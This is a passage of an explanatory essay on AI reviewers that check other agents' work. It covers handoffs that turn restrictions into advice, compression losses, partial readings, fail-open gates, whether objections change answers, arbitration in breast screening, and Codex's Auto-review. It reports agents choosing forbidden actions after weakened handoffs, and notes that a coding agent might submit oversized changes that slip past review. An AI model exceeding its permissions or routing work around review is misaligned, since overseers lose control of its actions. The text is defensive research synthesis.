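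Telling the reviewers that only verified authorization counts did not reliably help either. The instruction removed the problem for two Qwen models, but it made a smaller Qwen model more vulnerable, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many requests that had verified authorization.

### How a requirement becomes advice

In Hu's experiment, the warning was that nobody had checked a claim. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens to a problem that a reviewer has already found. Each of their 1,296 trials began with a reviewer that had all the information and correctly identified a reason to stop, such as a document lacking a required security approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and another model chose an action based on the handoff, without access to the full policy.

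In one example, the task was to send a summary to an outside company before a deadline. The handoff mentioned that an approval was missing but called it a formality that should not delay the summary. The acting agent acknowledged the missing approval and asked to send the summary anyway.

Three of the methods of passing on the finding, with 72 trials each, show how much the method matters:

| How the finding travelled | Restriction still in force | Agent chose a forbidden action |
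|---|---|---|
| Repeated compression | 2.8% | 31.9% |
| Compression that kept a fixed structure | 72.2% | 0% |
| Direct transfer | 100% | 0% |

The 100% figure is true by design, because the software carried the finding forward unchanged in those trials. The experiment also found that agents that received the finding this way never chose a forbidden action. One model simulated the repeated compression by writing all the stages in a single response, so a real chain might lose more or less. In a small test with two widely used agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, none of 16 restrictions survived repeated compression.

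The acting agents had instructions to stop if the handoff contained an explicit restriction but to continue if it contained only a caveat. The wording of the handoff therefore probably mattered more than it would for an agent that checks permissions itself.

Weakening a restriction often did no immediate damage. Structured compression weakened more than a quarter of the restrictions without leading to a single forbidden action, so a developer who looked only at the actions would have judged it perfect. The share of restrictions weakened also did not predict how often agents chose forbidden actions. Handoffs that left the next agent to sort out the approval weakened 76.7% of the restrictions, fewer than repeated compression did, but agents that received these handoffs chose a forbidden action 60.8% of the time.

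To see what a handoff needs to contain, Sun and colleagues split each finding into four fields:

- the instruction to stop
- the condition that remains unmet
- who can resolve it
- what the agent may safely do in the meantime

Researchers ran each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two agent set-ups. The agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time when the handoffs were not repaired, and never when all four fields were restored.

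In a related test with newly written handoffs, restoring only the instruction to stop cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. An agent that reads that an approval is missing may not conclude that it has to wait, so a reviewer should write "reject" instead of leaving the next agent to infer it from the findings. The other three fields still matter, because an agent that knows only that it must stop cannot tell whom to ask for the approval.

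Sun and colleagues also left the 64 handoffs unchanged and told the acting agents to check for authorization before doing anything. This cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. The instruction is a useful second safeguard, but the handoff is still flawed, and the next agent to read it may not have the same instruction.

### What is lost when each summary builds on the last

A verdict may lose information because it passes through several agents or because it is rewritten several times. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates these two causes. In the study, agents explored 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, scoring from 0 to 5 in each attempt. The rules of each world fit into 300 characters, and agents that received this short version nearly always succeeded.

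Liu compared four ways of passing on experience over eight attempts:

- One agent made all eight attempts and remembered everything.
- Eight agents made one attempt each, and each received the full record of the earlier ones.
- Eight agents each received only a 300-character note, but whoever wrote the note could read the full record.
- Eight agents each received a 300-character note, whose writer had seen only the previous note and one attempt.

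Each arrangement differs from the one before it in a single respect, so the gap between the first and the last splits into three parts:

total loss = change of agent + one compression + repeated compression

For each of three models, Liu ran all four arrangements on the ten worlds where that model's loss was largest. The table gives the loss in points, averaged over the last four attempts.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Share due to repeated compression |
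|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Changing the agent lowered the score little or not at all, and a fresh GPT-6 Astra with the full record did slightly better than one that had been running throughout. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. The choice of worlds exaggerates the size of the loss but not this pattern. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1-sol lost 0.64 points and regained 0.39 when the writer could read the full record.

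Better instructions did not make up for the missing record. When Liu asked GPT-6.1-sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open, it scored 1.57 on the ten worlds, compared with 1.65 with an ordinary note. With access to the full record and the same 300 characters for notes, it scored 3.47. Lengthening the ordinary notes to 1,500 characters did help, raising the score to 3.83.

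These agents were passing on rules they had only partly worked out, which is harder than passing on a finished verdict. Liu found almost no loss in worlds that GPT-6.1-sol could solve within two attempts. Still, when a note stated a fact correctly, the next note repeated it correctly only 89% of the time. If that rate held for every rewrite, about 56% of correct facts would survive five rewrites.

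The experiment is most relevant to long reviews, where the reviewer runs out of context and continues from its own summary. Suppose a reviewer must compare three files to find a bug but reads them in separate sessions. Its first summary may omit the detail that would reveal the bug, because that detail didn't look suspicious at the time. Liu recommends keeping the full record and writing every new summary from it. This takes more storage but no more room in the agent's working context.

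### Authentic records of only part of the work

A verdict can also arrive intact but cover less than it seems to, because the reviewer's software read only part of the work. Security measures such as digital signatures don't reveal this. A signature can show that nobody has changed a record since someone signed it. But if the software stops reading a page at a size limit and signs what it has, the signature is still valid, even though it covers only the beginning of the page.

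*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives figures from a report by Joel Hillier of Certisyn on the company's own register of 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of these (2.4%) because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the limit of the company's software. The figures show that an ordinary size limit can produce authentic records of incomplete readings, but because they concern web pages, they cannot show how often AI reviewers see partial evidence.

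Length is a poor test of whether a page has changed. In the same register, 294 of the 298 pages whose content changed between two readings had exactly the same number of bytes as before. Checking the length can show that a page was cut, if its correct length is known, but detecting an alteration requires comparing the content.

Lists have the same weakness. DigiCert, which issues security certificates for websites, ran a public log of certificates. In the discussion thread *DigiCert get-entries Outage* (2021), the company's Jeremy Rowley explained that the server had returned only part of the answer to requests for more than 15 entries. Every entry in a shortened list can be genuine, so checking the entries one by one will not reveal that others are missing. Detecting the gap requires a number from outside the list, such as how many entries it should contain.

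Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record an audit relies on should include a statement of its scope, covering whether the reading finished, what set of material it came from, and what was left out and why. A record without this statement could support conclusions only about the part that somebody observed. They keep the statement separate from their rating of how well a record resists tampering, because how complete a record is doesn't determine how secure it is.

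For a code review, the declaration might record that the reviewer read 38 of 41 changed files and skipped three that exceeded the size limit. An acceptance would then apply to those 38 files. The surrounding software should supply these numbers, because a reviewer may not detect that its input was cut. In the customer-service test where the reviewer's evidence stopped at 800 characters, whoever handled the rejection could have seen from a declared scope that the reviewer had not seen the whole order.

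### Getting the whole verdict to whoever decides

These failures suggest that a verdict should be a record with required parts, which software checks before anything happens:

| Part of the record | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| "Accept" or "reject", stated explicitly | The next agent treats a serious finding as advice |
| For each finding, the unmet condition, who can resolve it and what is safe meanwhile | The next agent knows that it must stop but not what to do |
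| The version of the work reviewed | An old verdict approves a newer version |
| What the reviewer read and what it skipped | A partial reading passes for a full one |
| An end marker with the number of findings | Something cuts the review off before its last warnings |

The end marker matters even if the verdict seems readable. Suppose a review begins with "accept, provided that the following two problems are fixed", and a length limit cuts off everything after "accept". Software that checks only for "accept" would approve the work. If it also requires the end marker and the right number of findings, it will detect that the rest is missing.

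The software should hold any work that lacks a complete, valid acceptance, but it should not tell the author that the reviewer found a fault when the review gave no verdict. In Tanveer's experiment, a rejection made the first model revise its solution. If empty reviews had counted as rejections, the model would have had to revise some correct solutions with no criticism to guide it. It is better to record "no verdict" and run the review again.

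The software should then send the original record straight to the person or program that decides. The reviewed system can add a reply, and a developer may well want a summary, but neither should replace the original.

Putting a verdict in a structured format does not remove the need to deliver it directly. Hu put the "unverified" status into a separate labelled field and had two models summarise the result. Qwen2.5-7B kept the status attached to the claim in 85% to 88% of cases, depending on the judge, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 10%. When the status was written in ordinary prose, Llama kept it every time, but Qwen did so in only 20% to 25% of cases. No format was safe with both models. Hu recommends carrying the status as separate data that stays attached to the claim, but did not build or test a complete system that does this.

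### The cost of failing closed

If reviews often time out, failing closed delays a lot of good work. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 code changes, of which 100 are faulty. It catches 56% of the faulty changes it reports on, but 16% of its reviews, at random, never arrive. If the software fails open, about nine faulty changes that the reviewer would have caught go through. If it fails closed, 160 changes have to wait, and 144 of those are sound, or about 16 for each faulty change that the missing reviews would have caught.

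The delay matters little if it lasts a minute and a second attempt succeeds. If losses are random, one retry would reduce the share of missing verdicts from 16% to 2.6%. But a size or rate limit will tend to block the same long changes every time, so they could wait forever. The software then needs a fallback, such as splitting the change into smaller parts or passing it to a person.

Delays add up faster for reviewers that approve individual actions, like the one in Codex, because the agent may be unable to continue without an answer. If each job needs 20 approvals and each approval has a 2% chance of timing out, about a third of jobs will stall at least once. People who see this every day may be tempted to switch the check off, which would be worse than occasionally missing a review.

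An agent that is halfway through moving a database, or is withdrawing a faulty update during an outage, may do more harm by stopping than by carrying on. Developers therefore have to decide in advance whether stopping or continuing is safer for each kind of action. An agent may reasonably proceed with a change that is easy to undo, label the work "not reviewed" and have it reviewed later, but a payment or a permanent deletion should wait until it has been reviewed.

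Failing open also favours work the reviewer cannot handle. If very long changes make the reviewer time out, a coding agent that submits one enormous change will get it through unchecked, while an agent that submits ten small ones will have to answer objections to each. If developers reward the first agent for finishing quickly, it may learn to submit enormous changes, even without intending to avoid review.

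## Whether a correct objection changes the work

Suppose the coding agent receives the reviewer's full finding that the fix fails for customers with no address on file. If the agent decides what to do next, it may repair the fix, change it in a way that doesn't help, or carry on without changing it. In the last two cases, the review doesn't improve the fix, even if the reviewer is nearly always right.

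*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of these happens on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. (This is a different team from the one that checked coding agents' reports against their logs.) The agents and the grader that compared submitted answers with the known ones all ran on gpt-oss-120b.

### A precise reviewer with little effect

The study compared two ways for agents to work together. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor produces an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with a diagnosis, which arrives in a separate advice field. In the discussion, three equal agents discuss the problem and settle on a candidate answer that all of them can see. Any of them can reject it or propose a replacement, and it goes to the grader only when all three approve.

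| Arrangement | Solved at first submission | Solved in the end | Tokens per problem | Grader calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 | 1.00 |
| One agent, up to three attempts | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline, up to three attempts | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 | 2.19 |
| Discussion, up to three attempts | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 | 1.35 |

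Agents working together in the pipeline solved 6.4 percentage points more of the problems than the single agent that could try again, but used about eight times as many tokens. On the two easiest of the ten difficulty levels, neither arrangement gained more than about two points over that agent.

The discussion solved more problems than the pipeline even though its reviewers raised far more false alarms:

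| Measure | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Catch rate | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct objections that changed the answer (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct objections that led to a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms after which the answer was still right | 92.1% | 70.8% |

Two thirds of the pipeline's correct objections left the answer exactly as it was. But low uptake is only part of the reason that so few of them led to a right answer, because the repair rate is a product:

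repair rate = uptake × chance that a changed answer is right

The share of wrong answers repaired is the uptake rate multiplied by the success rate of the resulting changes. This is 0.336 × 0.151, or about 5%, for the pipeline and 0.935 × 0.306, or about 29%, for the discussion. If the pipeline had matched the discussion's uptake but its changes had succeeded no more often, it would have repaired about 14% of the wrong answers, about half the discussion's rate.

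In one of the published examples, the task was to find the largest starting value for which a certain sequence stays bounded, and the executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline still submitted 1. Copying the reviewer's answer would also have failed, because the right answer was 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger.

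### What the uptake figure measures

Yang and colleagues count an objection as correct if the answer under review was wrong, even if the reviewer gave a bad reason. They count it as taken up if the next candidate has a different final answer, even if that answer is also wrong. The method of comparing answers has little effect on measured uptake, since treating equivalent expressions as equal raised the pipeline's rate only from 33.6% to 34.0%.

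Whether a correct objection changes the work depends on the rules of each arrangement. A member of the discussion who rejects the shared answer can propose a replacement, which may immediately become the new candidate answer. Some of the 93.5% therefore comes from this procedure rather than from persuasion.

For the same reason, the comparison cannot show that uptake caused the difference in accuracy. The two arrangements also differ in their instructions, what each agent remembers, who can see the candidate and who must approve it. The pipeline had two rounds of work per attempt, while the discussion had four rounds of talk and up to two of approval. The two are also much closer after subtracting the right answers that review made wrong. Over a whole attempt, review corrected a net 5.8% of the pipeline's candidates and 6.7% of the discussion's. Much of the discussion's lead may therefore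 come from the agents talking the problem through before there was a candidate to review.

A smaller replication with another model supports the caution that high uptake does not guarantee good results. On 835 of the problems, agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B showed an even wider gap in uptake, 9.2% in the pipeline and 74.2% in the discussion. Yet the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems, while the discussion solved only 58.7%, slightly fewer than a single agent with several attempts (60.5%).

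Yang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by changing only how criticism reached the executor within the pipeline. In one version, the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake to 20% or less. The executor could satisfy the rule by writing the acknowledgment and then repeating its old answer.

In another version, the software placed the criticism in the executor's working context, next to the current answer. Accuracy rose to 86.3%. Uptake was higher than with forced acknowledgement, but at 25% or less it was still lower than in the ordinary pipeline, so uptake can't explain why this version was more accurate than the ordinary one. This version may have produced better answers earlier, which would leave mainly the harder cases for the reviewer to object to.

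Allowing more rounds of revision also raised accuracy to 86.3%. But the share of false alarms that turned a right answer into a wrong one rose from 8.3% to 18.3%.

### Uptake in everyday code review

Outside mathematics, researchers rarely have a grader to determine which objections were correct, so they measure how often any comment leads to a change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

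A suggestion counted as adopted only if it survived into the merged program. When a reviewer proposed specific code, the researchers checked whether the new code was closer to the proposal than to the original. When a reviewer only described a change, they used a language model to judge whether later edits addressed it, and its judgements matched theirs in all 50 cases they checked.

OpenAI's figures for its own reviewer are higher. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests.

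Neither study measures uptake in the sense used here, because both count wrong comments along with correct ones. On Codex's pull requests, 46% of comments were acted on, which means uptake was 46% if every comment was correct, but 100% if the only correct comments were the ones acted on. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, a team has to sample the ignored comments and check whether they were correct.

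Trębacz and colleagues accepted a lower catch rate in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. When the reviewer's job is to help train a coding model, they instead try to catch as much as possible.

### When ignoring the reviewer protected the work

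Tanveer's pilot study, in which some reviews went missing, shows what can happen when a reviewer is less precise. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Every reviewer saw the same solutions. When a reviewer rejected one, Gemini revised it once, and the revision became the final answer without another review.

With gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, as the reviewer, accuracy rose from 52% to 64%, and no right answer became wrong. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it caught more of the errors, 85% compared with 56%. But it also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers (35%), while gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. Accuracy with self-review was 58%, a gain that could be due to chance. The difference between 58% and 64% could also be chance, so the study's firmer result is about what each reviewer rejected:

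| After a rejection | Self-review | Reviewer from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 | 0 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

Gemini's self-review raised false objections to 18 correct answers. Gemini ignored 15 of them and changed the other three answers to wrong ones. In one of those three cases, the self-review objected to a correct answer of 17 by citing an irrelevant piece of geometry, and Gemini changed the answer to 7. The damage was limited because the executor ignored most of the false objections, so counting only the three spoiled answers would make the self-review seem fairly harmless.

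The study does not show that coming from another family made gpt-oss-20b the better reviewer. It was the only model of comparable ability from another family, and it differs from Gemini in many other ways. The third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, also came from another family, but it rejected only two solutions and changed no answers, while doubling the number of tokens used.

Ignoring the reviewer wasted most of the good objections in Yang's pipeline, but the executor also kept its answer right after 92% of false alarms. In Tanveer's self-review, ignoring objections saved most of the right answers that the reviewer challenged, though Gemini also left nine wrong answers unchanged after correct objections. Whether ignoring the reviewer does more good than harm depends on how often the reviewer is right and on what happens when the author tries to comply.

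### When a forced response helps

Let q be the reviewer's precision, s the chance that revising a wrong answer makes it right, and d the chance that revising a right answer makes it wrong. The average gain in right answers per objection is:

gain = q·s − (1 − q)·d

Now suppose that the author has to change its answer after every objection. If a problem has only one right answer, changing it always makes it wrong, so d = 1. (All three of the right answers that Gemini changed were therefore bound to become wrong.) The rule then helps only if:

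s > (1 − q) / q

At least one revision in nine has to succeed if precision is 90%, and at least two in three if it is 60%. The table applies this to the two studies, using the success rate of the changes the agents made to wrong answers.

| Set-up | Precision | Success rate needed | Success rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, pipeline | 86% | 16% | 15% |
| Yang, discussion | 64% | 55% | 31% |
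| Tanveer, self-review | 69% | 44% | 28% |
| Tanveer, other family | 96% | 4% | 50% |

Only the last reviewer was good enough to justify forcing a change, and Gemini already changed its answer after 24 of that reviewer's 28 rejections. In the pipeline, forcing changes would have fixed about as many answers as it spoiled, despite the good objections that the executor ignored. With self-review, it would have spoiled another 15 right answers and fixed perhaps two or three wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 58% to about 46%, below its level without any review. These estimates are probably too favourable to forced changes, because an agent is more likely to change an answer voluntarily when it can see how to fix it.

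Other experiments suggest that revisions often fail. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested 14 combinations of model, test and method, in which models debated one another or reconsidered their own answers. When a model changed its answer, the new one was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time. At those rates, a reviewer would need precision of 68% to 94% before forced changes did any good. The models tested are now old, and current ones may well revise better.

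Requiring a response is much less dangerous than requiring a change. In Yang's discussion, members had to deal with every objection before submitting, but they could keep their answer. They gave up 29% of the right answers that someone wrongly objected to. By the formula, the discussion gained about eight right answers per 100 objections, but it would have lost about 16 if every objection had forced a change.

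A more detailed objection can make a revision more likely to succeed. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models had up to ten tries at each problem, with feedback from a reviewer that knew the correct answer but could not reveal it. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems when the feedback explained the mistake, 26.7 percentage points more than when it only said that the answer was wrong. Yet all the models scored below what they could have reached by using the feedback fully. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same wrong option after being told it was wrong.

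But detail makes mistaken objections more persuasive too. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired agents that had answered a question separately, one correctly and one incorrectly, and let one revise its answer after a message from the other. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions.

| What the revising agent received | Wrong answers corrected after a right message | Right answers kept after a wrong message |
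|---|---|---|
| Only a chance to revise | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| The other agent's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| The answer and the reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |
| The same, with instructions to check the claims first | 56.9% | 67.2% |

Adding the reasoning doubled the number of corrections, but it also made the agent abandon most of its right answers. The instruction to check each claim against the problem roughly halved both effects. It made the agent more cautious about all messages but didn't clearly improve its ability to tell good ones from bad. By these figures, the instruction is worthwhile only if about half or more of the messages are wrong, so it would do harm with a precise reviewer. Qwen3-4B is a small model, though, and a stronger one might check claims better.

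Training may help an author distinguish good objections from bad. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a method that aims to teach a model to change its answer only when a fresh analysis supports the change. The method counts abandoning a correct answer under criticism as a separate kind of failure. In programming, a reviewer can also attach a failing test. The coding agent can then run the test instead of weighing an argument, although it still has to confirm that the test expects the right result.

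### Blocking release without forcing a change

A rejection can also stop the work from going out without requiring the author to change it. These are different powers, and they suit different reviewers. Blocking does not depend on whether the author can repair the work. It pays if the harm that the blocked errors would have done exceeds the cost of holding up sound work:

q × harm from a released error > (1 − q) × cost of holding a right answer

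Tanveer released every revision, but the counts also show what would have happened if the software had held all rejected solutions back.

| Rule | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Right answers held | Wrong answers held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 52 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-review, revise and release | 58 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Other family, revise and release | 64 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
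| Self-review, block | 34 | 7 | 18 | 41 |
| Other family, block | 51 | 21 | 1 | 27 |

gpt-oss-20b looks like the better reviewer for revising answers. When reviews are used to block answers instead, self-review is less precise but lets through only a third as many wrong answers, while holding 17 more right ones. That makes self-review the better choice for blocking if releasing a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as holding a right one. This comparison ignores the work of dealing with the wrong answers held, and gpt-oss-20b would have caught more errors if all its reviews had arrived. A reviewer that would do damage by forcing changes may therefore still be useful for deciding which answers to hold.

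Reviewers that can block work sometimes block correct work. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system of AI agents that tries to solve open mathematical problems, the critic helped keep out wrong solutions on almost all the problems. But at every stage it rejected one solution that human referees later judged correct apart from minor revisions, and it accepted another that they rejected. Requiring several reviewers to agree makes wrongful blocking more likely. *Viva La Vida* (2026), which concerns AI agents searching for proofs, traces a failure of its verifier to a rule that required unanimous approval and counted any review that ended in an error as a rejection. If one of five reviewers crashes under such a rule, no proof can pass.

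A reviewer is less able to block wrong work when the author can keep resubmitting. Suppose a reviewer misses a quarter of wrong answers, at random, and an author submits three wrong versions in a row. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. On one problem in *ProofCouncil*, a critic that remembered the earlier rounds accepted flawed versions at seven different points, while a critic that started fresh each time rejected them all.

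After a rejection, the author should be free to revise the work or defend it with evidence, and a fresh review should cover whatever it submits. Keeping earlier versions also helps. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) describes a controller that decides after each round whether to accept the current draft, return to an earlier answer or revise again. On a set of reasoning problems, the first drafts were right 60.3% of the time, and always revising four times raised this to 68.8%. The controller reached 68.4% with about half the computation, so most of the extra revisions added little. A blocking gate likewise needs a limit on the number of new versions, after which someone other than the author and the reviewer settles the dispute.

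## Who may overrule a reviewer

When an author and a reviewer can't agree, someone other than the author should decide. Breast-screening programmes have long dealt with similar disagreements. In Norway, two radiologists separately score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the woman hears that her result is normal. Either radiologist can require a discussion, but not a recall, by giving a 2 or more. Two radiologists then discuss the images and decide whether to recall her, and they consult a third if they still disagree.

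*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women in this programme for two years after screening. Two British units have published smaller audits. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) covers Coventry, where a third reader settles disagreements. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) covers Portadown in Northern Ireland, where disagreements are settled at a meeting.

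| Programme | Disputed cases | Recalled | Cancers found | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 | 11.6 |
| Coventry | 5,635 | 1,519 (27%) | 128 | 10.9 |
| Portadown | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 | 6.8 |

All three dismissed most of the disputed cases and still found many cancers among the rest. In Norway, 23% of the cancers found by screening were among the disputed cases. A programme that recalled women only when both readers objected would have missed them all.

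### Cancers among the dismissed cases

The Portadown meeting recalled 312 women, 40 of whom had cancer. Finding out whether it missed any cancers requires following the 503 women it dismissed. Of the 27,008 disputed cases that Norwegian radiologists dismissed, 340 (1.3%) had a cancer diagnosis within two years.

Not all of these were mistakes. About 0.55% of the women whom both readers had passed were also diagnosed with cancer in that time. At that rate, we would expect about 147 cancers among the dismissed women even if the flags had meant nothing. The other 190 or so are more likely to be related to what one reader noticed, though Martiniussen and colleagues caution that some may have been in the other breast or in a different part of the same one.

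Recalling all the dismissed women would have found at most those 340 cancers earlier, with 78 false alarms for each cancer, and would have raised the share of women recalled from 4.1% to 9.6%. On these figures the dismissals look defensible as a group. As a compromise, Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening dismissed women again after one year instead of two. A software team could similarly release a disputed change and schedule an early second look at it.

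A British audit found a similar rate over a longer period. In *Does arbitration work?*, Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) checked 829 cases that a unit in Shropshire had dismissed after arbitration. At the next routine screening, 11 of the women (1.3%) had a cancer in the same breast.

Arbiters can also overrule two readers who agree. Norwegian radiologists dismissed 3,234 of the 14,204 cases that both readers had flagged, and 54 of the women whose cases they dismissed (1.7%) had a diagnosis within two years. In 2017, a unit in south-west England began sending nearly all recalls from women's first screenings to a meeting. Omidiji, Toth and colleagues (2024) report in *Arbitration of prevalent round recalls* that recalls fell from 12.4% to 8.4%, while cancers found rose from 6.2 to 13.8 per 1,000 women. The meeting can explain the fall in recalls, but something else must have changed in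 those five years to raise the rate of cancers found, since cancelling recalls doesn't find any.

### When only the AI objects

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI each gave a verdict without seeing the others'. If any of the three raised a flag, two radiologists met to decide on a recall. At this meeting they could see the AI's score and the places it had marked. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report totals for each combination of readers, and subtracting one from another shows what happened to the flags that only the AI raised:

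| Who had flagged the mammogram | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist | 4,104 | 1,629 (40%) | 250 |
| Only the AI | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 |

Unlike the first readings, the arbitration was not blinded. Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists leaned towards dismissing the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had already looked and seen nothing.

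Nobody yet knows whether the 1,811 dismissals were right. Only women who were recalled had further tests, so the trial could not count cancers among women who were not recalled. The researchers planned a follow-up to look for cancers that the AI had flagged and the meeting had dismissed. The follow-up was still pending when AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* covered a later paper from the trial, and no result seems to have appeared since.

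Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 15% of those flagged by a radiologist. This hints that the people at the meeting demanded stronger evidence when only the AI had flagged a woman. If so, they dismissed some women whom they would have recalled if a person had raised the same flag. But the higher cancer rate among recalled women can't show how many of the dismissed women had cancer.

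A British study has better evidence because it used old mammograms from women whose later history was known. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI for 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases under each centre's usual rules.

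The arbiters overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had flagged a woman without cancer. They also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or developed it by her next screening. Letting all the overruled flags stand would have meant about 25 more false alarms for each extra cancer detected. The original screening had found only 13 of the 93 cancers. The other 80 surfaced later, so catching them would have been the kind of early detection that people hope AI will provide. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together had flagged 32% of the cancers that surfaced between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

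The arbiters had some reason to be unconvinced. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong places. A recall might still have found the cancer, but an arbiter who saw healthy tissue at a marked spot judged that spot correctly. The AI also did not compare the images with the woman's earlier mammograms, as the arbiters could. It gave no reasons or confidence scores, which made its objections hard to check and easy to dismiss even when they were right.

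In German screening, by contrast, the radiologist whose reading the AI disputes can accept or reject the warning. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. This is a far larger share than the Swedish meetings accepted, but the German system warns only about the most suspicious images, so the difference doesn't show that the person under review is a better judge.

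### An AI reviewer that can refuse an action

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It is the reviewer mentioned earlier that can stand in for a person when the coding agent asks to exceed its normal permissions. Codex runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what triggers a review:

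- a command that needs wider permissions
- a blocked network request
- an edit outside the permitted folders
- a call to a connected app that requires approval
- a visit to a new website in the browser

Anything the sandbox allows goes ahead without review. Because the boundary is a fixed rule, Codex cannot decide which of its risky actions to have checked, unlike the main agent in *Solver Agent*, which could decide which of its calculations to have checked. But Codex can still do harm inside the boundary, and the reviewer will never see it.

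The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. It sees the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the visible updates from the agent under review, and relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't see that agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. It is less separate than a code reviewer could be, because it sees the agent's own account of its work along with the evidence. But it needs some of the conversation, since whether a deletion is reckless can depend on what the user asked for.

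If the reviewer refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. Codex must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the software ends the agent's turn. The second limit is needed because any outcome other than a refusal resets the consecutive count. An agent that made a harmless request after every two refusals would never reach three in a row, but it would reach ten in total by its fourteenth request.

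A timeout does not count as a refusal. The software correctly tells Codex that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, but it doesn't prove the action safe either.

The agent cannot overrule a refusal, but the user sometimes can, by choosing it from a list of recent refusals. This approval allows one retry of that exact action, which goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer sees that the user has approved the action, but can still refuse if its policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. A company can set part of the policy, and its version takes precedence over the user's. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further requirements that administrators impose and users cannot override, such as keeping Codex inside the sandbox.

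### What Auto-review stops and what it misses

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

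The published measurements come from two very different kinds of data:

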